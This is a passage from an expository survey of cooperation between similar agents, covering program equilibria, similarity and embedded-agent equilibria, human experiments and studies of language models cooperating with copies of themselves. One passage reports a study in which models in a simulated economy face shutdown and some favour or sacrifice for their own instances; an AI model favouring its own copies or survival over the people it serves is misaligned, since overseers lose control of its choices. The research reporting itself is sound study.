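| Approach | What it compares | Who knows the result | Reasoning |
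|---|---|---|---|
| Readable programs | The text of two programs, or what follows from it | Each program, by reading the other | Causal |
| Difference signal | Two policies, with some error | Each policy, as a single number | Causal |
| Similarity equilibrium | How likely one player is to follow the other's change of choice | Both players | Evidential |
| Embedded agents | An agent's policy and the world around it | Nobody for certain; each agent has prior beliefs about it | Evidential |

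### Programs that read each other

Suppose Rose and Bill each write a computer program to play for them, and each program receives the full text of the other before it chooses. Each of Howard's 1988 programs cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) traces the same program to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee.

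If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If Rose submits anything else, the texts differ, Bill's program defects, and she gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so submitting this one is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, even though joint defection is the only equilibrium of the original game.

This cooperation does not require a quasi-causal premise. Bill's program responds to the text of Rose's program, so Rose's choice of program causally affects what Bill's program does. Even a causal decision theorist such as Lewis could therefore submit Howard's program.

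However, the rule is fragile, because both programs defect if Bill adds a blank line to his copy. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues described FairBot, which can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on proving the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, the result in logic that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

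1. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If *P* has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates. Both will then cooperate, so *P* will be true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2 from the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *P*.
5. Each FairBot finds such a proof and cooperates.

The two programs may be written quite differently. A program that always defects cannot exploit FairBot, because a sound system cannot prove that such a program will cooperate. The original FairBot can search for a proof without limit. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length, and showed that these programs also cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough.

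Oesterheld and colleagues count Howard's program as similarity-based but not FairBot, because FairBot only has to establish what the other program will do. They also doubt that either approach suits modern AI, because agents can rarely read each other completely and a neural network would have to process another network at least as large as itself.

### A signal of how much two policies differ

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore give each player much less information. Rose and Bill each submit a *policy*. Each policy receives one number before it acts, which indicates how different the two policies are. A mediator might supply the number, or the players might infer it from a shared code base.

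In their simplest example, each policy is a threshold. The policy receives a number equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error. It cooperates if this number is no higher than its threshold and defects otherwise. The error is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, separately for each policy.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and the error never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate. Suppose Bill keeps his threshold at 1 and Rose considers changing hers. In the standard game, she gets 2 whenever Bill's policy cooperates and 1 whenever her own defects.

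| Rose's threshold | Her policy cooperates | Bill's policy cooperates | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 1.5 |

No change makes Rose better off, so joint cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, but only just, because she can lower her threshold as far as 0.5 without losing anything. If she lowers it by 0.1, her own policy becomes 20 percentage points less likely to cooperate, because her threshold is lower and the distance between the policies is greater. Bill's becomes only 10 points less likely to cooperate, because only the distance has changed for him. His probability of cooperating thus falls half as much as hers, which corresponds to the correlation gap of 0.5 that Rose needs under EDT. Here the response is causal, so CDT gives the same answer. If each act of cooperation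 were worth 3 to the other player instead of 2, lowering her threshold to 0.9 would reduce her payoff from 3 to 2.9, giving her a definite reason not to change it.

The players can also get stuck at lower levels of cooperation. Any common threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and so is any pair of thresholds at or below 0, where both policies always defect. If the error instead follows a bell curve, the only equilibria in the standard game are common thresholds at or below the curve's peak, so the policies cooperate at most half the time and each player gets at most 1.5.

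Under some unusual measures of difference, even unequal outcomes can be equilibria. Rose's policy might always cooperate while Bill's does so two-thirds of the time, which gives her 1.33 and him 2.33. For this to be an equilibrium, the measure must assign no difference to their policies but a large difference to two copies of Rose's. Oesterheld and colleagues rule out such measures by requiring, among other things, that no two policies count as more similar than two copies of the same policy. They then prove that in symmetric games that work like an exchange of gifts, such as Rose's, an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Otherwise the player with less could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

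They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complicated prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation pays −1 and full defection −5. When two randomly initialised networks took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting, and in all 26 runs at least one of them scored below −5. A network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents until its opponent does the same, so adaptation didn't move either network towards cooperation. They then repeated the experiment with networks first trained to do well against both copies of themselves and random opponents. In 26 of 28 runs these networks settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. Ordinary learning can therefore sustain this kind of cooperation once it exists, though much of it was lost as the networks adapted to each other.

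The signal makes cooperation causally worthwhile only because the players fix their policies before those policies are compared. If Rose could see the number and then make a new choice, she would get 1 more by defecting, whatever the number was. Rose and her perfect twin are in that position when they choose alone in their cells.

### Similarity as the chance of being followed

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for players who are in that position and reason evidentially. Take a symmetric game in which both players make the same choice, *s*, and Rose considers switching to *s′*. Let *k* be the probability, in her eyes, that Bill would switch with her. Otherwise he sticks to *s*. The common choice *s* is a *similarity equilibrium* if no alternative would give her more:

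u(s, s) ≥ *k* × u(s′, s′) + (1 − *k*) × u(s′, s)

The first entry in each bracket is Rose's choice and the second is Bill's. Either choice may be a probability of cooperating. The same condition must hold for Bill. When *k* is 0, Bill never follows, and the condition is the one for a Nash equilibrium. When *k* is 1, he always follows, and *s* must be the best choice for both to make, as in Hofstadter's superrationality.

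In the standard game, Rose can test both common choices.

- If both cooperate, she gets 2. By switching to defection she would expect *k* × 1 + (1 − *k*) × 3 = 3 − 2*k*, which is no improvement if *k* is at least ½.
- If both defect, she gets 1. By switching to cooperation she would expect *k* × 2 + (1 − *k*) × 0 = 2*k*, which is no improvement if *k* is at most ½.

Joint cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when *k* is above ½, and joint defection is the only one when *k* is below ½. At exactly ½, any shared probability of cooperating gives an equilibrium.

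This threshold of ½ corresponds to the 75 per cent average chance of matching that Rose's game required before, not to a 50 per cent chance. Two strangers who toss coins match half the time, but their similarity is 0. Suppose Bill follows Rose with probability *k* and otherwise cooperates with a fixed probability *p*. He then cooperates with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)*p* if she does and (1 − *k*)*p* if she doesn't. The difference is *k*, so *k* equals the correlation gap.

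The definition adds more in games where the players could settle on several outcomes. In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters who go for the stag get 5 each, anyone who goes for a hare gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting hares is a Nash equilibrium because neither hunter gains by switching alone. With similarity *k*, a hunter who switches to the stag can expect 5*k*, so hunting hares stops being an equilibrium once *k* exceeds 0.6, and only the better outcome, where both hunt the stag, remains.

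Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of *k* between 0 and 1. One example, with *k* = 0.45, is a game in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2.

- If both name 5, a seller who undercuts to 4 expects 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 6 = 5.1, which is more than 5.
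- If both name 2, a seller who jumps to 5 expects 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 0 = 2.25, which is more than 2.

The sellers are too different for a high price to be stable, but similar enough that each would gain by raising a low one. No price in between is stable, and neither is any mixture of prices. The same is true for every *k* between 0.4 and 0.5. A version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 2, a tie 1 and a loss −2 has no equilibrium for any *k* strictly between 0 and 1. If both players always choose rock, either does better by switching to paper. If both choose at random, each expects ⅓, and either does better by always choosing rock, because the other may then do the same and a tie pays 1.

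Kundu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in symmetric games with two players and two acts, such as Rose's, if both players agree on *k*. They also prove that as *k* approaches 1, any equilibrium that exists gives nearly as high a payoff as the best common choice. In a two-player game with *k* at 0.9, the shortfall is at most a tenth of the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs.

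They offer the definition mainly as a description of how AI systems choose, and acknowledge that a causal theorist would reject it as advice. The definition also takes *k* as given, and *k* measures only how likely one agent is to do what the other does. The definition therefore does not supply the measure of shared reasoning that Leslie needed.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring shared reasoning. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. AIXI treats its own policy as outside the world it predicts. An *embedded* agent instead has beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which includes both its environment and its own policy. It predicts its own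 actions along with its observations, and learns from both.

An embedded agent's act is therefore evidence about which universe it inhabits. Meulemans and colleagues study repeated games in which, whichever of these universes is real, no agent's act affects what the others do in the same round. The link between the agents' acts comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which universe is real. Rose was in the same position when she knew that Bill shared her temperament but did not know what that temperament was.

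The agent chooses by EDT, using the probability of what it will observe given its act. Meulemans and colleagues use EDT because it allows forms of cooperation that CDT does not, and because today's AI models estimate conditional probabilities and cannot easily represent outside interventions. These are good reasons to study such agents, but a causalist could accept both and still defect.

**Measuring similarity.** Let *w* be the agent's prior probabilities, π a policy it might have, and ν an environment, which may contain other agents. The degree of similarity is

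S = log [ *w*(π, ν) / (*w*(π) × *w*(ν)) ]

S measures how much more probable a combination of policy and environment is than it would be if the two were unrelated. Suppose Rose thinks there are two equally common kinds of player and is 90 per cent sure that Bill is of her kind. The probability that both are of the first kind is 0.45, compared with 0.25 if their kinds were unrelated, so S is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits. If S is zero for every combination, an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

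The measure shows how strong a link is but not its direction. If Rose were 90 per cent sure that Bill was of the opposite kind, each mismatched pair would also score 0.85 bits, but she would have no reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues accept that S also counts links between dissimilar policies.

A second measure compares programs directly. Two programs share *algorithmic information* to the extent that a description of both can be shorter than two separate descriptions. Two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, whereas two copies take little more than 1,000, because the second needs only an instruction to repeat the first. This measures what two agents have in common without counting how often they agree. But agents can share almost all their information and still always choose differently, as the two programs with consecutive serial numbers do.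 The measure also affects an agent's choice only through the conditional probabilities, so this approach still relies on EDT.

**Why simple worlds contain similar agents.** A *Solomonoff prior* halves a universe's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description, so a universe with two copies of an agent is far more probable than one with two particular unrelated agents of the same complexity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

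That gives an agent a reason to expect some similarity, but not necessarily enough to cooperate. There are about 2^1000 unrelated programs of 1,000 bits, and together they can be more probable than the single copy, even if each one is very improbable.

One of their examples shows how much the starting belief matters. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each begins with a probability α that the other is its copy, and otherwise takes the other's policy to be a random draw from the same pool as its own. Unless α is above ½, they start by defecting. Let *m* be the share of the pool, weighted by probability, that would have defected in every round so far. After an unbroken run of joint defection, an agent's probability that the other is its copy is

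α / (α + (1 − α)*m*)

Since a copy always makes the same choice and an unrelated agent chooses independently, this is also the correlation gap. The agents cooperate once the gap exceeds ½.

Suppose that α is 0.1, that 5 per cent of the pool always defects, and that half of the rest drops out with each round of defection. After four rounds *m* has fallen to about 0.109 and the probability of a copy has risen to just over 50 per cent, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But if 20 per cent of the pool always defects, the probability never rises above 36 per cent. The agents then defect forever, even though they are identical, because two agents that always defect would have produced the same record.

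Both results are what Meulemans and colleagues call *subjective embedded equilibria*. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to EDT, given the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about what actually happens. They can be wrong about what would have happened if the agents had acted differently, so the self-confirming beliefs Armstrong described, in which each player expects the other to match, are sufficient.

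For acts that an agent is certain not to perform, Meulemans and colleagues fill in its beliefs as Spohn did for his dependency equilibria.

An *embedded equilibrium* replaces these private beliefs with a shared set of possible universes and a probability for each. The set might reflect genetic kinship or a rule that a program plays against itself. Whenever an agent considers an act it would never perform, it uses these probabilities to predict the others' response. The actual universe must belong to the set, and each agent's policy must be the best one given these predictions. Rose and Bill can both cooperate in equilibrium if the set contains only universes in which they have the same policy, but they can only defect if the probabilities make their policies independent. The definition makes the disputed premise explicit, but whoever specifies the universes still has to justify it.

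Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents playing an infinitely repeated game will eventually get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. The result requires the agents to see all of one another's past moves, know their own payoffs, and compute their best policies exactly. They must also assign every possible history a nonzero probability, so that they can assess any action.

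The most demanding assumption is that each agent's prior gives some weight to the universe it is actually in, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet because that universe contains the agents themselves. Suppose Rose adds Bill's actual policy to the list of policies she thinks he might have. Her own best policy may then change, so that it no longer appears on Bill's list. If he adds it, his policy may change in turn. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with an idealised predictor that can reason about agents who use the same predictor, and they prove that such a predictor exists mathematically.

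Even then, the theorem does not guarantee that the agents will cooperate. Agents who defect for ever because they started with too little belief in their similarity have also converged. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions. In a one-shot game, Rose has no record to learn from, so her choice depends entirely on her initial beliefs.

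## How people and language models choose against similar players

Experiments can show whether agents act on a quasi-causal link, but not whether they should. Even showing whether they do is hard, because observers see the same cooperative choice whether a player treats her choice as settling the other player's, wants the other player to do well, or has not thought the game through.

### Choosing the act that is good news

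In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but do not cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Some had heard that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and others had heard that a shorter time was the healthy sign. The students tended to change their times in the direction they had heard was healthy, though holding an arm in cold water does not improve the heart.

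This has the structure of the smoking lesion, and the students behaved as plain EDT seems to recommend. But most of them denied having changed their times on purpose. According to the tickle defence, a student who admitted to holding on for the sake of the result would have learned little about his heart from a longer time. So the students look less like open followers of EDT than like people who deceived themselves about why their times had changed so that they could still take the result as good news.

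The second experiment was about voting. The idea, as summarised in Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, is that people know their own decision to vote is correlated with the decisions of people like them. Quattrone and Tversky asked students to imagine supporting a party in a close election. Some read that turnout among the parties' supporters would decide the result, and others read that voters with no party would decide it. One extra vote has equally little effect in both cases, but a supporter's own turnout is a sign of what the decisive group will do only in the first. Students who read the first account were more willing to vote.

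Quattrone and Tversky called this the "voter's illusion". The students were under an illusion if they believed that their votes would cause others to vote. If they only took their own turnout as a sign of other people's, they reasoned as Leslie does about his fellow Democrats, and calling that an illusion assumes that he is wrong. The students were also reporting what they would do in an imaginary election, which takes less effort than voting.

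### Cooperating until the other's move is known

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had students play a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas on a computer, each against a different opponent. Sometimes the students learned the opponent's move before choosing. They cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they did not know.

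The pattern violates the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if you would choose an act whether you learned that something was true or false, you should also choose it without knowing. Many students defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

Caring about the other player explains only part of this. Students who wanted to reward cooperation had the most reason to cooperate when they knew the opponent had done so, yet only 16 per cent of students cooperated in that case. If the students had the same concerns throughout and weighed each possibility, their rate of cooperation when they did not know the opponent's choice should have been between 3 and 16 per cent. Kindness and fairness therefore leave at least 21 percentage points of the actual rate unexplained.

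EDT can explain the rest, since a player's own choice stops being evidence of her opponent's move once she has seen that move. The results fit Leslie's notion of ensuring less well, because he holds that it does not depend on what anyone knows.

Shafir and Tversky offered a simpler explanation, that people under uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. They explained some results from Wason's selection task the same way. In that task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, and there is no other player for them to resemble. If the same lapse occurs there, the students need not have had any view about similarity. The experiment also did not vary how similar the opponents were, as a direct test of the evidential explanation would require.

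Varying the payoffs also does not settle whether people who cooperate are following EDT. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four games that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. Each participant played once. Cooperation rose from 23 to 60 per cent as that payoff rose, although defection was dominant in every game. A follower of EDT would respond the same way, because a higher payoff lowers the correlation gap she needs to favour cooperation. But so would a kind player, because her cooperation would do more good. Participants' expectations of cooperation were close to the actual rates and rose with the payoff, so players who like to return a favour also had more reason to cooperate.

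In 1999 Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger reported that identical twins cooperated with each other more than fraternal twins did in a prisoner's dilemma. Identical twins resemble each other more, as a quasi-causal explanation requires, but they are also more closely related and often closer emotionally. The pairs also played repeatedly, so each twin could reward or punish the other. To isolate the effect of similarity, an experimenter would need players who are alike, play only once, and have no emotional tie.

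### Telling language models how similar they are

Language models come closer to meeting those conditions, since a researcher can start every game afresh and state any degree of similarity between the players. Recent models rarely cooperate without a prompt about similarity. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes tests of six models in several social dilemmas. They averaged 0.072 on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

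In August 2026 Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Rose's. They told each model to maximise its own points, gave it a percentage for how similarly the two players "reason and come to conclusions", and said that the other player had the same information. They raised the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers from each model at each step. A model could answer with a probability of cooperating. To limit costs, they mostly chose cheaper models and set them to reason briefly.

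| Model | Response as stated similarity rose from 0 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | Switched abruptly from full defection to full cooperation |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | Moved from full defection to full cooperation over several steps |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | Moved from full defection to full cooperation |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed the two acts at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |
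| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Always defected |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperated most, at 70 per cent, when similarity was 80, then fell back to zero |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent similarity. The point at which a follower of EDT should switch to cooperating depends on what the other player does when the similarity fails. At 60 per cent similarity, if the other player defects in the remaining 40 per cent of cases, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 1, and the switch should come at 50 per cent. If the other player instead does the opposite of what the model does in those cases, defecting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, and the switch should come at 75 per cent. Most of the models that did such calculations made the first assumption. Claude Haiku made the second in one answer, where it compared 1.6 with 1.4 at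 80 per cent similarity.

Kundu and colleagues then changed the payoffs. Multiplying them all by 3 or 10 made no difference, as expected. When they raised the value of the other player's cooperation so that the payoff for mutual cooperation was 5 or 10, the calculated threshold under the first assumption fell to 20 or 10 per cent respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once similarity reached a level between 10 and 30 per cent. In the standard game, Gemini's switch to cooperation was sharper and closer to the calculated 50 per cent when it reasoned for longer. These models were evidently weighing payoffs by similarity, not just responding to friendly wording.

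Changing the wording or the game disturbed the pattern. When the prompt said "30 per cent different" instead of "70 per cent similar", Gemini behaved much as before, but Gemma cooperated only at zero difference and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating. In a game with three players, each could keep one unit or contribute it to a pot that grew by half and was split equally. The threshold is again 50 per cent, because only the expected number of other contributors matters. Yet above 60 per cent similarity, only Gemini contributed at high rates. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed. In chicken, some models took low similarity as a sign that the other player would do the opposite. Gemma drove straight on when the other driver was 0 per cent similar, on the reasoning that such a driver would presumably swerve.

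### What the models wrote

Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every level of similarity, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments from symmetry, of the kind Hofstadter called superrational, became more common as similarity rose and appeared in up to 96 per cent of answers. So the models probably did not cooperate out of kindness, an explanation that is hard to rule out in people.

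GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent similarity, reasoning that defection is better whatever the other player does and that the other player would reason the same way and defect too. Claude Haiku sometimes gave the same argument at 100 per cent, which may be why its cooperation fell sharply there. Both models correctly inferred that the players would make the same choice. Like the defectors among Hofstadter's friends, they did not treat this as a reason to cooperate, even though mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection. Kimi's answers at 50 per cent, where the two acts tie, split on the same issue. In one answer it cooperated because mutual cooperation was attainable, and in another it defected because defection is the dominant act.

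Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why a model chose as it did. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) compared changes in three models' choices with the models' written reasoning. They could read GLM 5.3's full reasoning, which usually mentioned the relevant motive when the model's behaviour changed. They had only summaries of GPT 5.6 Sol's reasoning, and these barely reflected some large changes in its behaviour.

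### Scores that carry no information

Even under EDT, a stated similarity gives a player reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about how the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues therefore told five of the models where the similarity score supposedly came from. The sources included questions about Newcomb's problem, a questionnaire on career interests (with items such as how much one would like to drive a bus), and coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to each player.

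The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated at high scores even when the scores measured only how often two random sequences agreed. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the random scores as meaningless, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time when the score reached 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected, as always. Kundu and colleagues compare cooperation based on random scores to the finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. Gemini, Grok and Qwen had even cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

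To base similarity scores on the models' real answers, Kundu and colleagues gave the five models 150 questions from each of four tests and calculated how often each pair agreed. They also asked each model to judge its similarity to another from the other's answers and explanations. The models seldom gave the same answers on a test of expert knowledge, and when they saw those low scores, they defected almost every time and averaged 1.02 points each. When they judged the similarity themselves from the same test, they rated it much higher and averaged 1.62 points. Scores based on agreement about moral dilemmas or personality questions led to an average of about 1.72 points, which is 72 per cent of the gain from full defection to full cooperation. In Tewolde's tests, which used slightly different models, contracts that let players pay each other for cooperating achieved about 80 per cent of that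 gain.

These averages don't show the risk of trusting the score. GPT 5.4 mini gave the same answers as the other models often enough to produce high scores on several tests, but it defected regardless of the score. A model that cooperated with it because of a high score would get nothing.

### Shared identity or shared reasoning

A model that plays a copy of itself may respond to the likelihood that they will choose alike, or to the fact that the other is in some sense itself. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models in a repeated public goods game either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves. Being told they were playing themselves did not by itself make the models more cooperative. Most contributed less than they did with another AI agent when the prompt asked them to put the common good first, and more when it asked them to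 put themselves first. The differences were at most four points, but a gap of two or three already existed in the first round, before the models had any past choices to react to.

Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tested whether models cooperate with copies of themselves out of loyalty or because they expect a copy to choose as they do. They analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and varied both who the other player was and whether it would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choice was correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so their apparent loyalty to copies was a response to expected agreement.

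That fits both EDT and quasi-causation, because a stranger who reaches the same conclusion presumably reasons in a similar way. To tell the two apart, researchers would need players whose choices are correlated without shared reasoning, like the pair matched by an organiser.

In August 2026, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues reported in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that models which plan ahead consistently settle into cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Their agents infer how similar they are from a record of play instead of reading a percentage. According to Kundu and colleagues, the record covers either earlier games between the two agents or separate games that each played against the same scripted characters. Meulemans and colleagues explain the cooperation by the theory of embedded agents, who treat their own deliberation as evidence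 of what a similar partner will do. The version with separate games is stronger evidence for this explanation, because neither agent has had a chance to reward or punish the other. But even that record may reveal that a partner is generous as well as similar, which a percentage does not.

Perrault and Wilder's October 2026 study gives more weight to identity. They placed GPT 5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy where each instance of a model paid 10 credits a round for its upkeep and shut down if its balance fell below zero. The models chose how to divide credits and tasks between themselves and another instance. Every prompt described the other instance as a duplicate with the whole conversation so far, and the wording differed only in whether it was called a "continuation" of the model or a "fork".

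GPT 5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The two descriptions imply the same similarity, so expected agreement cannot explain the difference. Perrault and Wilder attribute it to the model's concern for an instance it treats as close to itself. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone, and usually valued another instance's credits as highly as its own, whether or not the two were alike. It was less protective of an instance that spent its spare credits on video games.

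Perrault and Wilder also looked for cooperation based on predictability. They told the models that the evaluation would run many times under varying conditions, and that success meant a high average number of credits. This gave any agent that expected its copies to follow the same policy a clear reason to help them, but GPT 5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish. Only Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its own copies over other instances, and it may have taken the instruction to mean a high total across copies. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can alter these models' behaviour dramatically, so the results may not hold in other settings.

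A model that values its copy's credits is like a twin who cares about the other twin, so it could cooperate even if it follows causal decision theory (CDT).

### Training against copies

Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues built a benchmark of Newcomb-like questions to test which decision theory models accept. Some questions test competence, such as whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should wear a sleep mask. Others test attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy that has already been assigned to move second without seeing the first move. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models leaned more towards EDT, and Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.7.

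The August 2026 study *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes how training can reverse that tendency. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 by *reinforcement learning*, which makes highly scored answers more likely, on 32 one-shot games against another instance of itself. Most games used Rose's payoffs minus 1, so a player who cooperated lost one point and gave the other player two. In one game, two stallholders at a fair each chose whether to keep their price or slash it. No prompt used words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi still recognised the dilemma.

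The scoring worked as follows.

1. Kimi answered the same prompt 16 times.
2. Each answer received the average number of points it would earn against the other 15.
3. Training made an answer more likely if its score was above the group's average and less likely if it was below.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. Each defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and scores 24/15 = 1.6. The average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. A defector scores 17/15 more than a cooperator whatever the mix. If all 16 cooperated, each would score 1 and training would change nothing, but the first answer to defect would score above average, and defection would become more common. Eventually every answer defects and scores 0.

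Like CDT, this scoring measures how well one answer does while the others stay the same. It never compares a group of cooperators with a group of defectors. The study cites a related proof by Bell and colleagues (2021) that, in some settings of this kind, one class of learning agents can settle only on the behaviour CDT recommends.

The training also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. In 1,000 samples, it became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. It agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational in 18 of 20 attempts, up from none before training. On the benchmark's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from fitting only EDT to fitting only CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so the change extended well beyond the games used in training. The researchers deliberately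 made the effect easy to obtain, and they do not know how large it would be in ordinary training.

Kimi's new answers are poor evidence for CDT because they came from a scoring rule, not a better argument. The same caution applies to answers that favour other theories. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in all 100 attempts, but repeated answers from one model are not independent judgements. A model's answers about Newcomb's problem may reflect the texts it was trained on and the responses that training rewarded.

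Experiments are more useful for measuring how closely two players are linked, which determines what EDT recommends. Two instances of a language model with the same weights and prompt share a probability of cooperating, but they are not perfect twins in Leslie's sense. They may act differently because models usually choose their words partly at random. The formula for a voter who treats herself as a sample of her party also gives the correlation gap here. If Kimi treated every probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the gap would be (1/12)/(1/4), or one third. Cooperation under EDT requires a gap of one half, so Kimi should defect against its own copy. If it were sure that it either always or never cooperates in such games, the gap would be 1 and it should cooperate. If researchers told it exactly how often it cooperates, the gap would be zero.

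With software, researchers can also carry out interventions that philosophers have to imagine. They could overwrite one instance's answer and see that the other's stays the same, as a causal theorist expects. They could also change the weights that both instances share, as Kimi's trainers did, and see both answers change, as a follower of FDT expects. Neither result would surprise either side, because they disagree only about which of these changes an instance should imagine when it decides what to do. The instance's choice in the game cannot settle this disagreement.
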